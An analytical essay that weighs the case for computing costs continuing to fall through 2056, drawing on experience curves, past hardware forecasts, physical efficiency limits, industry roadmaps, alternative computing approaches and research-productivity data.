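Projecting a trend by date treats improvement as a function of time. An alternative is to treat it as a function of production. In a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, Theodore Wright found that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This literature calls that rule Wright's law and uses "Moore's law" for any steady exponential fall in cost over time.

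Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law with a fixed drift on 51 products and found that they forecast about equally well. This is because, under Wright's law, the logarithm of cost falls by some multiple ω of the growth in the logarithm of cumulative production. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, the logarithm of cost falls by ω × r every year, which looks exactly like a fixed drift. Wright's law could do better only if production growth had varied a lot, which would have allowed a more precise estimate of ω, but for most products growth was smooth. Lafond and colleagues also based their Wright's-law forecasts on the true future production figures, which nobody forecasting to 2056 will have.

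The two laws give different forecasts if production slows. Suppose cumulative output of computing hardware has been growing at a logarithmic rate of 90 per cent a year and ω is one half. Both laws then give a logarithmic gain of 45 per cent a year, or a 730,000-fold improvement over thirty years. If output growth halves, the calendar forecast does not change, but Wright's law cuts the yearly gain to 22.5 per cent and the thirty-year total to about 850-fold. These inputs are invented, but the Wright's law forecast does depend heavily on output growth, and spending on AI chips has lately supplied over half of the growth in capacity sold.

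Researchers have not settled which law describes the cause of falling costs. Lafond and colleagues cite work on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially, which is evidence against Wright's law. Lower costs may also be driving production, rather than the reverse, since cheaper goods sell in larger numbers. If production does lower costs, a government or company can speed up progress by buying more, an effect that a projection based only on time leaves out.

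### Is the growth speeding up?

Some researchers think a constant rate is too cautious. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tests whether a constant doubling time fits six measures of progress, covering data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each with and without cost taken into account. It includes only the record-setting machine at each date, and five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

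An ordinary exponential does not fit any of the six. The test used a family of curves with one adjustable shape parameter. When the parameter is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential. When it is below zero, the doubling time shortens by the same amount every year. The estimates were all below zero by a statistically significant margin.

Taken literally, such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If the doubling time were 1.5 years in 2026 and shrank by a twentieth of a year annually, it would hit zero in 2056. Nagy and colleagues point out that physics rules this out, so growth of this form has to break down before then, and that the dates are too uncertain to mean anything.

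Nagy and colleagues then tried two other shapes. One, proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. The other joins two ordinary exponentials at a break, much like Nordhaus's account, which has a turning point around 1944. Both fit the data well. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the exponential with a break did better than the double exponential on five of six measures, but by margins that Nagy and colleagues consider too small to settle the question. The curves nearly coincide over the historical period but diverge widely after it.

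A single speed-up in the 1940s would be a reason to extend the post-war average to 2056, but continuing acceleration would make that average far too low. Nagy and colleagues took their data from a collection published in 2006, so later experience offers a rough check. Continuing acceleration should by now have pushed doubling times well below the post-war average of 1.5 years, but estimates since then for AI chips, the fastest-improving part of the industry, run from 1.7 to 2.5 years. The single speed-up has held up better, although Nagy and colleagues warn that anyone who accepts one change of trend has to allow for more.

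### Kurzweil's chain of technologies

Kurzweil attributes continued exponential growth to a succession of technologies. In his account, which Fisher and Severini (2025) trace in *Making AI Inevitable*, each technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing exponentially and then flattening as it nears its limits. By then a successor is climbing its own, steeper curve, so overall growth continues. Kurzweil calls this pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns and extends it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a merging of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

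Kurzweil applied the idea to chips in a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). Intel's chairman had just predicted ten to twenty more years of Moore's law, after which key parts of transistors would be only a few atoms wide. To see what might happen then, Kurzweil charted 49 calculating machines built since 1900. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat ones, and he favoured building them from carbon nanotubes, hexagonal lattices of carbon atoms that can serve as transistors.

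History gives him some support. Price-performance kept rising as relays gave way to tubes, tubes to transistors and transistors to chips, and people in the industry often failed to foresee the next step. The computer designer Gordon Bell describes two cases in his talk *The Folly of Prediction*. In 1969 a panel of experts forecast the future of computer memory assuming it would still use magnetic cores, but semiconductor memory replaced cores during the 1970s. Later, CMOS chips displaced the faster, hotter circuits used in supercomputers, and Cray Research, the leading American maker, kept using the older circuits too long.

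But a successor to the silicon transistor has to arrive in time. Bell cites chip pioneer Carver Mead's rule that a new physical effect takes about eleven years to go from first observation to commercial success. By that rule, a technology that could carry the trend through the 2040s would have to appear in a laboratory by the 2030s at the latest. More than 25 years after Kurzweil's talk, nearly all processors still use silicon transistors.

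Fisher and Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, object to Kurzweil's reasoning. A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if a new curve always begins at the right time, and nothing in the fitted shape explains why one should. They make the same objection to Kurzweil's best-known critic, Theodore Modis, who argues that everything subject to competition runs into limits and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one big S-curve for an exponential. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to American internet use and got a ceiling of about 72 per cent of the population, but the share is now around 92 per cent and still rising. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about when the curves level off. That is fair, but it means the forecast depends on a date that neither man can derive from his curve.

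Fisher and Severini's examples show that a good fit to the past is weak evidence about which curve growth will follow next, though they do not show that computing will slow down. Fisher and Severini also describe the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and based a law of acceleration on it. Adams later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

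In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi argued in 2002 that the law never described the industry accurately and survived because its meaning kept changing. Moore's 1965 claim was about the number of components on the chips that were cheapest to make. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips. In the 1980s the law came to mean a doubling of transistors every 18 months, and in the 1990s a doubling of processor power, then of computing power at a fixed price.

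Tuomi also questions whether Moore's famous forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 came true. The chip that Moore offered as proof held 16,384 bits. His chart placed it at about 32,000 components, his calculation used 64,000, and Intel dropped the product after a few months. Intel's first 64-kilobit device came out in 1979. If Tuomi is right, the industry fell short of the forecast by a factor of roughly two to four, or reached it a few years late.

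Tuomi also points to economic conditions that he considers unusual and thought were already changing. Chip makers sold general-purpose processors and left customers to pay for most of the design work by writing software. For decades, chip makers could count on buyers for whatever they managed to make, so supply set the pace.

Tuomi's criticism applies more to the popular versions of Moore's law than to the price record, which Nordhaus measured directly. It undermines the idea of a steady pace that can continue by itself, and Nordhaus's data support him on this, since the pace differed greatly from decade to decade.

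### How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

The forecast closest in form to a thirty-year projection is Bell and Gray's *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), which tried to describe the computers of 2047. They called it "safe" to predict machines at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If progress continued at 60 per cent a year, the rate they observed then, the gain would be 10 billion-fold.

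The safe figure comes from an industry roadmap, which projected 450 times as many transistors per chip by 2010. After that, growth of only 16 per cent a year would be enough to reach 100,000 times. On this path, the gain by 2026 should have been 450 × 1.16^16, or about 4,800-fold. The faster path gives 1.6^29, or about 830,000-fold.

Peak arithmetic speeds allow a rough comparison between a 1997 PC and recent chips. A good PC of 1997, with a 300 MHz Pentium II, could do at most one floating-point operation per clock cycle, or 300 million a second. An eight-core, 5 GHz desktop processor that does 32 operations per core per cycle reaches about 1.3 trillion a second. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra does 80 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, and 2,500 trillion in its fastest 16-bit format.

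| Compared with a PC of 1997 | Gain by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bell and Gray's safe path | 4,800-fold |
| Ordinary desktop processor, 32-bit | 4,300-fold |
| AI chip, 32-bit | 270,000-fold |
| Bell and Gray's path at 60 per cent a year | 830,000-fold |
| AI chip, 16-bit | 8 million-fold |

For the ordinary PC, the cautious forecast was almost exactly right and the trend forecast was nearly 200 times too high. The AI chip does much better but costs much more. A late-1990s PC sold for about $2,000, or about $4,000 in today's money, while the H100 cost about $28,000 and Blackwell chips cost even more. Dividing the AI chip's gain by ten to allow for its price leaves a gain per dollar of around 27,000-fold in 32-bit arithmetic and around 800,000-fold in 16-bit. So only chips that specialise in one kind of arithmetic on short numbers have kept to the 60 per cent path.

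Their dated predictions also had mixed results. The roadmap forecast 8-gigabyte memory chips for 2010, but the largest on sale that year held half a gigabyte. It also forecast processors doing 15 billion instructions a second, which PCs reached early. Bell and Gray themselves expected that around 2030 a computer would do 100 trillion operations a second, enough to render a film like *Toy Story* in real time. Blackwell Ultra had nearly reached that speed in 32-bit arithmetic by 2025, but it cost far more than the workstation they had in mind.

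Bell tracked how his own predictions turned out. In 1972 he told an MIT audience that chips would improve for six more years and then level off, but they were still improving 25 years later. He attributes the mistake to the three-year product cycle, because engineers can see about two generations ahead and tend to assume progress will stop there. His 1975 forecast that a million-dollar time-shared computer would cost $8,000 by 1997 proved accurate. In the late 1990s he judged that a supercomputer could reach a million billion operations a second by 2010, and IBM's Roadrunner did so in 2008.

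Bell, however, was too optimistic about software. In 1960 he expected useful speech recognition within twenty years, and by his own reckoning it took forty. Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* was also too optimistic about software, though almost exactly right about storage. It predicted that in about fifty years computers would store around a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), and that a questioner would fail to tell one from a person at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of conversation. A typical PC of 2000 had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory, but no program could yet converse that well.

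In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, extended the hardware trend and thought it likely that by 2030 people could build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A million-fold gain in thirty years requires growth of 58 per cent a year, practically Nordhaus's average, and implies a gain of about 160,000-fold by 2026. A 1 GHz PC of 2000 could do at most four billion 32-bit operations a second. Today's desktop processor is about 320 times as fast. The Blackwell Ultra AI chip is 20,000 times as fast as the 2000 PC in 32-bit arithmetic and about 600,000 times as fast in 16-bit, so Joy may be right by 2030 if his forecast covers AI chips and the calculations can use 16-bit numbers. For desktop computers, he will be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand unless progress speeds up dramatically in the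 next four years.

These few cases are a poor sample because they survive partly by being famous. The PC and AI-chip comparisons also use peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. Allowing for this, projections of steady growth at 55 to 60 per cent a year have been far too high for ordinary computers since the late 1990s, but roughly right for specialised ones. Engineers who forecast a halt within a few years were also badly wrong.

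### The newest forecasts erred low

Forecasts about AI have a much shorter history. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, report that the field has too few resolved predictions to tell good methods from bad. Expert opinion also shifts quickly. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median estimate of when machines would outdo people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues trust trends in compute more, because these depend on hardware economics and on investors spending their own money.

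Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI predictions against events in October 2026 and found that most had been too low. The general public and the "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

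Todd also underestimated progress. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. He expected four sources of progress to keep improving AI through 2028: pretraining on large bodies of data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), extra computing time while a model works on an answer, and software that lets models act as agents. So far all four have. But his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, which he meant to continue the existing trend, were too cautious.

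Todd's evidence covers a year and a half in one fast-moving field and measures the abilities of AI systems. Those abilities depend on spending and software as well as chips, so AI can improve faster than every forecast while the price of a calculation falls more slowly than it did in the 1990s.

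## How much further can chips improve before physics stops them?

Most projections of cheaper computing to 2056 assume that engineers will keep getting more calculations out of each joule. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so once the energy per calculation stops falling, a chip can run faster only by producing more heat. The price of a calculation also can't fall below the price of the electricity it uses. The most detailed estimate is that ordinary silicon chips could become at most 200 times as energy-efficient as they were in 2022. At past rates of improvement, they would reach that limit in the 2030s or 2040s.

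### Where a chip's energy goes

A circuit has to add or remove a small electric charge at a transistor's control terminal each time the transistor switches. The wires between transistors hold charge too, so the circuit has to charge the whole length of a wire to send a signal. In both cases the energy ends up as heat. Transistors also leak a little current when they are off.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energy figures for modern chips, given here in femtojoules (fJ). A femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule.

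| What the chip does | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switch one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 fJ |
| Send one bit across the chip | 600 fJ |
| Fetch one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |
| Send one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80,000 fJ, more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Wires also take a growing share of the energy as chips shrink. A millimetre of wire holds about the same charge however thin it is, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which wires accounted for about half of the power used for switching, and they think the share has risen since.

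Leakage once looked likely to overtake both. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older flat ones, they would waste about 520 watts. Chip makers avoided this in the 2010s by adopting transistors shaped like fins, with the control terminal wrapped around three sides. With these, the same calculation gives a leakage of about a hundredth of a watt.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and an erased bit has only one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. It equals k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature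 T takes an amount of heat

E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ho and colleagues use 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is too small to affect their result. In 2012 physicists confirmed the principle by resetting a one-bit memory made from a microscopic bead in a laser trap, an experiment cited in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

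The H100 uses about 700 fJ for each 16-bit operation, counting everything on the chip. At the theoretical minimum energy per bit, that is enough to erase 240 million bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation has to erase about ten bits, and concludes that chips could improve by roughly six orders of magnitude before reaching the limit. Forethought calls this a rough note, and working switches cannot get anywhere near the limit.

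The obstacle is thermal noise. A switch holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and random heat sometimes pushes an electron over it. For a barrier of height E, the chance in any one attempt is about e^(-E/kT). At the Landauer limit, where E = kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the stored bit is effectively random. If each transistor allows one attempt per cycle, a chip with 80 billion transistors running at 1.8 GHz has about 10^20 attempts a second. A barrier of 30 kT would then let through about 13 million errors a second, and a barrier of 60 kT about one every nine days.

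Real circuits use far more energy than that. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a talk by Frank and Edwards (2023), cites an industry roadmap in which the energy of a typical logic signal stops falling around 2030 at 0.2 fJ, or about 48,000 kT. A signal has to drive several transistor channels at once, along with the wires and the next gates. The talk puts this overhead at 30- to 40-fold, not counting the channels themselves.

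### How efficient could silicon become?

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on the energy used by one 4-bit operation, because operations on short numbers need the least energy. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires and left out leakage, which they expect to stay small. Both the switching and charging energies depend on capacitance and the square of the voltage. Since nobody knows how far each quantity can improve, they gave each one a range.

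| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads (today's value) |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

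The lowest transistor count comes from a known circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any cycle. The highest count assumes that all of them switch and that control circuits add another factor of ten, roughly the overhead in an H100. The voltage range excludes the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts because at that voltage a transistor passes only four times as much current when on as when off.

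If every quantity takes the middle value of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use a little over 0.05 fJ. Ho and colleagues also repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. In most draws, either the transistors or the wires used much more energy than the middle value and accounted for most of the total, so the average was about 0.2 fJ per operation, or 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule.

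Ho and colleagues assume that energy per operation rises with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the ceiling at 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, and they summarise the remaining room as 50- to 1,000-fold.

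This estimate is only as reliable as the ranges behind it, which were chosen by judgement. It also counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from memory. A complete chip that spends most of its energy moving data could stop improving well before its arithmetic does.

Frank and Edwards expect much less improvement. They project that individual logic gates will improve only about twofold on the roadmap to 2037, and about eightfold before thermal noise becomes a problem. Both men work on the alternative technology that their talk promotes. Their figure does not necessarily contradict the 200-fold estimate, however, because it leaves out better chip design. In their comparison of the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022, energy efficiency rose 41,570-fold, about 200-fold from better devices and 208-fold from better design. If devices have only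 an eightfold gain left, design would have to supply another 25-fold to reach the 200-fold estimate, which would take about fifteen years at the 1997–2022 rate.

### When would chips reach the ceiling?

A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. The date when chips would reach the ceiling, counting from the H100's launch in 2022, depends on the doubling time and on where in the range the ceiling lies.

| Doubling time for energy efficiency | Ceiling at 50-fold | Ceiling at 200-fold | Ceiling at 1,000-fold |
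|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years (average for 1946–2009) | 2031 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 2 years (Rahman's figure for AI chips) | 2033 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 2.6 years (Koomey, after 2000) | 2037 | 2042 | 2048 |
| 3 years | 2039 | 2045 | 2052 |

All twelve dates fall before 2056. The central estimate is that silicon, improving at the twentieth-century pace, would reach its physical limits in 2034, twelve years after 2022, and four of those years have already passed.

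Chips have used up little of the headroom in those four years. NVIDIA rates its new Rubin processor at 4,000 trillion 16-bit or 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, guidance before the launch put its power draw at roughly 1.8 kilowatts.

| Arithmetic | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated ceiling | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
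| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130-fold |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240-fold |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a doubling time of six years. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is about 3.4 times as efficient, because Nvidia has again devoted more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. If progress continued at the 16-bit rate, chips would not reach the ceiling until after 2060, because they would be improving at only a quarter of the old speed. Rubin's 4-bit operations use about 51 fJ each, already below the 100 fJ floor for silicon given in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. That paper partly credits its figure to Ho and colleagues, whose own figure is far lower.

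The efficiency ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the hardware became free and the electricity bill stayed the same, calculations would be 11 times cheaper. If chips also became 207 times as efficient, calculations would be about 2,300 times cheaper. Moving all the work from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers as well would make them about 36,000 times cheaper.

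Thirty more years at the post-war average pace would require a 730,000-fold improvement. Even the optimistic 1,000-fold ceiling, combined with free hardware and 4-bit numbers, gives only 176,000-fold. Ordinary silicon chips therefore cannot keep the twentieth-century pace until 2056 unless electricity also becomes several times cheaper. They could still match the middle estimate for AI chips, about 12,600-fold, but only with low-precision numbers and nearly free hardware.

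### What the chip makers plan

Imec, a Belgian research centre, develops manufacturing processes with companies including TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and its roadmap guides much of the industry. Each step on the roadmap is a *node*, with a name such as N2 for "2 nanometres" or A7 for "7 ångströms" (0.7 nanometres), though no part of an N2 chip measures 2 nanometres. Published accounts of the 2026 roadmap give somewhat different dates. The first set below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* and Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). The second comes from Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, which notes that its dates mark the end of development, not the start of production.

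| Node | Tom's Hardware and Always Be Curious | Mujtaba | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 2031 | Ruthenium begins to replace copper in the finest wires |
| A7 | 2033 | 2034 | Transistors stacked in pairs |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 2036–2037 | Wires of new materials such as platinum cobalt oxide |
| A3 | 2038 | 2040 | Denser stacking |
| A2 | 2041 | 2043 | Channels one layer of molecules thick |
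| Below A2 | – | 2046 | Further use of these thin channels |

Logic circuits need two kinds of transistor, which now sit side by side. Placing one on top of the other saves area without making either smaller. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, imec expects stacked pairs "most likely from A7 onwards", where A7 is a future generation of chip manufacturing. It reports that a new way of connecting the lower transistor from underneath raised its current fivefold, and that the share of lower transistors that survived manufacture rose from 45 to 85 per cent. An 85 per cent survival rate is still too low for a commercial chip, which needs nearly all of its billions of transistors to work.

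Silicon becomes a problem around A2. Shorter transistors need thinner channels to stop current leaking, but electrons move much less easily through silicon channels thinner than about 10 nanometres. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* proposes materials such as molybdenum disulphide, which forms layers only 0.7 nanometres thick. Imec had a working transistor made with such a material by 2024. But the insulating film next to the channel does not stick well to these materials, and nobody has found a single material that suits both n-type and p-type transistors. Imec plans to try the new materials first in less demanding parts of the chip, such as power switches.

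The roadmap shows modest gains in density. A basic logic cell shrinks from 48 by 132 nanometres at N2 to 39 by 50 at A3, so about 3.2 times as many fit in the same area, a gain of 10 per cent a year over twelve years. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber gives a larger gain, 10- to 12-fold, but does not attribute it to imec. It says 3.2-fold comes from finer wiring and the rest from stacking and better design. Mujtaba puts the gain from stacked pairs at 1.6- to 1.8-fold, which would bring the total to less than 6-fold, so better design would have to double that to reach the site's figure.

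Even a 12-fold gain in density by 2046 would be far below the old pace. Over those twenty years, Moore's law would give a gain of about 1,000-fold, and price-performance would rise about 8,100-fold at the post-war rate. Density would supply at most a factor of 12 of that price-performance gain, and less if each new process also costs more per chip. The remaining factor of almost 700 would have to come from elsewhere.

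### Stacking whole chips

Engineers can also stack finished layers of circuitry, with memory directly above or below the processor. Older connections between stacked chips sit 40 to 50 micrometres apart. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0*, bonding copper directly to copper should reduce this spacing to below 2 micrometres, which would fit at least 400 times as many connections into the same area. Data then travels micrometres instead of centimetres, which saves energy because most of the energy goes into moving data. According to Always Be Curious, moving fast memory from a separate stack to the layer beneath the processor cuts the energy used per bit about tenfold.

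Heat is harder to deal with. Stacking adds circuits but no extra surface for removing heat, and the inner layers are farther from the cooler. Frank and Edwards illustrate the problem with the industry's roadmap to 2037. With the planned improvements in density and speed, each square centimetre would do 14.6 times as much work but use about eight times as much power, so a 700-watt chip would become a 5,600-watt chip of the same size. Keeping the power constant would mean slowing a processor from 3.18 GHz to 440 MHz, which would reduce the gain in work to about twofold.

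Light could reduce the energy used by longer connections. An optical signal does not have to charge a wire, so the energy it needs depends mostly on converting between electricity and light and hardly at all on distance. Always Be Curious reports that imec's roadmap brings optical connections into the chip package at the A10 node, around 2031. This would reduce the energy needed to send data between chips, but the arithmetic would use as much energy as before.

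### Calculating inside the memory

A more radical approach does the arithmetic where the data is stored. Each cell in a grid stores a number as its electrical conductance. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, the current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along each column. This multiplies and adds a whole table of numbers without moving them. *Neuromorphic* chips borrow other features from the brain, such as artificial neurons that send signals only when something changes.

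*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* compares several of these chips with the H100, which is rated at up to 5.65 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Intel's Loihi 2 reaches 15 trillion and IBM's memory-based HERMES up to 9.8 trillion. Rubin, an ordinary digital chip, now reaches 9.7 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic and 19 trillion in 4-bit. The operations differ, so the comparison is loose, but four years of conventional development have erased most of the advantage these designs had over the H100.

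Cells that store numbers as conductances differ from one another and drift over time, and converting their analogue signals back to digital uses energy. Software for chips that work with neuron-like spikes is also immature. According to the review, neuromorphic chips are likely to do best in robots and sensors, and unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's processors in data centres any time soon.

Matching the brain's efficiency may also gain less than one might expect. Frank and Edwards very roughly estimate that the brain uses 29 fJ each time a synapse passes on a signal, against 253 fJ for an 8-bit operation on the H100. If the two do comparable work, the gain would be about a factor of nine.

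### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 does not show which input produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, the controlled-NOT gate takes two bits, a and b, and outputs a together with a bit showing whether a and b differ. Both inputs can be recovered from the output, so the gate erases nothing and has no minimum heat output. But intermediate results pile up, and the machine has to run steps backwards to clear them.

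Saving the energy in practice also requires gentler switching. When a circuit with capacitance C connects abruptly to a supply of voltage V, it loses ½CV² as heat, whatever the resistance of the wiring. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, which is called *adiabatic* switching, the loss falls to about CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth, and a resonating circuit can recover most of the remaining energy for the next step. Slower switching improves efficiency until leakage, which continues however slowly the circuit runs, becomes the main loss.

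In simulations by Frank and Edwards, adiabatic circuits did up to about 400 times as much switching as ordinary ones for the same power, but gains that large require very low power. At standard voltages, the best result was a 21-fold gain at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, and the H100 dissipates about 86. The output of ordinary circuits grows in proportion to power, while that of adiabatic circuits grows roughly with its square root, so the 21-fold advantage would disappear at the H100's power density. If a hundred stacked layers shared the same power, each would run slowly and the advantage would be about tenfold. Reversible computing therefore depends on many layers of very cheap transistors.

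Hardware for this approach is still at an early stage. Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank works, sent a test chip for manufacture in 2020, and his group patented a circuit for recycling the energy in 2023. Their circuit simulations use two of Sandia's own processes, with features of 350 and 180 nanometres, sizes that the leading chip makers used in the 1990s. Ho and colleagues left the approach out of their ceiling because chip makers would have to redesign their devices substantially to use it. For the approach to rescue the trend by the 2040s, it would have to go from test circuits to full processors within about fifteen years.

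### Why quantum computers are not a general replacement

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Fifty qubits can be in a combination of about a million billion states at once, but measuring them yields only fifty ordinary bits. The machine therefore can't be used, as people often assume, like a computer doing a million billion calculations in parallel. To gain anything, a programmer needs an algorithm that makes wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other.

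Such algorithms exist for a few kinds of problem. Some, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, are expected to speed up enormously. For many others, the known improvement is much smaller. Finding one marked item among N, for example, takes an ordinary computer about N steps and a quantum computer about √N. Suppose an ordinary chip checks 10^15 items a second and a quantum computer takes 10,000 steps a second, because correcting its fragile qubits' errors is slow. Both would take about four months to search 10^22 items, and the quantum computer would be faster only on larger searches. These speeds are invented, but a quantum computer with slower steps is faster only when the search is large enough for the square-root saving to make up the difference.

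Most everyday computing, including the large multiplications in AI, applies simple arithmetic to large amounts of ordinary data. On a quantum computer, loading that data into qubits and reading out the results would cancel much of any saving. Quantum computers may therefore make some valuable calculations possible, but they would not make the average calculation cheaper.

### The ultimate limits

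Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, asked in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) how fast a computer could be if engineering were no obstacle. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states a second, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram laptop and assumed that all of its mass was converted into usable energy through E = mc². The laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, but it would be a ball of radiation at about a billion degrees.

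Rubin's peak is 3.5 × 10^16 four-bit operations a second, about 34 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's bound. At the post-war average rate, computers would take about 175 years to close the gap, so the bound allows thirty more years of growth at almost any rate anyone has proposed. The limits that matter before 2056 come from heat, thermal noise and the charge on wires, and they depend on the technology in use. Lloyd's bound was the same in 1975 as in 2005, so engineers could not have used it to predict that Dennard scaling was about to end.

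## Can money, electricity and research effort grow fast enough?

Even where physics allows better chips, somebody has to pay for them. The chip industry kept up its twentieth-century pace by hiring more researchers and building more expensive factories every decade. AI companies have also sharply increased their spending and electricity use recently. Some of these inputs cannot keep growing at their recent rates for even ten more years.

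### More researchers for every doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their method, which they describe in a 2017 working paper, starts from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

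"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in the chip industry by dividing the growth rate of transistors per chip by the number of researchers. It takes the growth rate from Moore's law, a steady 35 per cent a year (logarithmic). For the number of researchers, it uses the number of highly skilled workers that 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers could have hired with their combined research spending. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

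The size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. Chip companies also do research on other things, and the share of Intel's patents that covered semiconductors fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the semiconductor share of each company's research, the increase in research shrank to 8-fold, while a broader measure gave 26-fold. Intel's figures alone give 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that increase mostly reflects the company's growth.

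If research productivity kept falling by 6.8 per cent a year, doubling transistor counts every two years would require about 7.7 times as many researchers in 2056 as in 2026. If the number of researchers stayed constant, each doubling would take longer than the last. Transistor counts would then rise about 300-fold in thirty years instead of 33,000-fold, assuming each gain in density makes the next one harder by as much as it did between 1971 and 2014. Both calculations start from a two-year doubling, which Koomey's data suggest ordinary processors no longer achieve.

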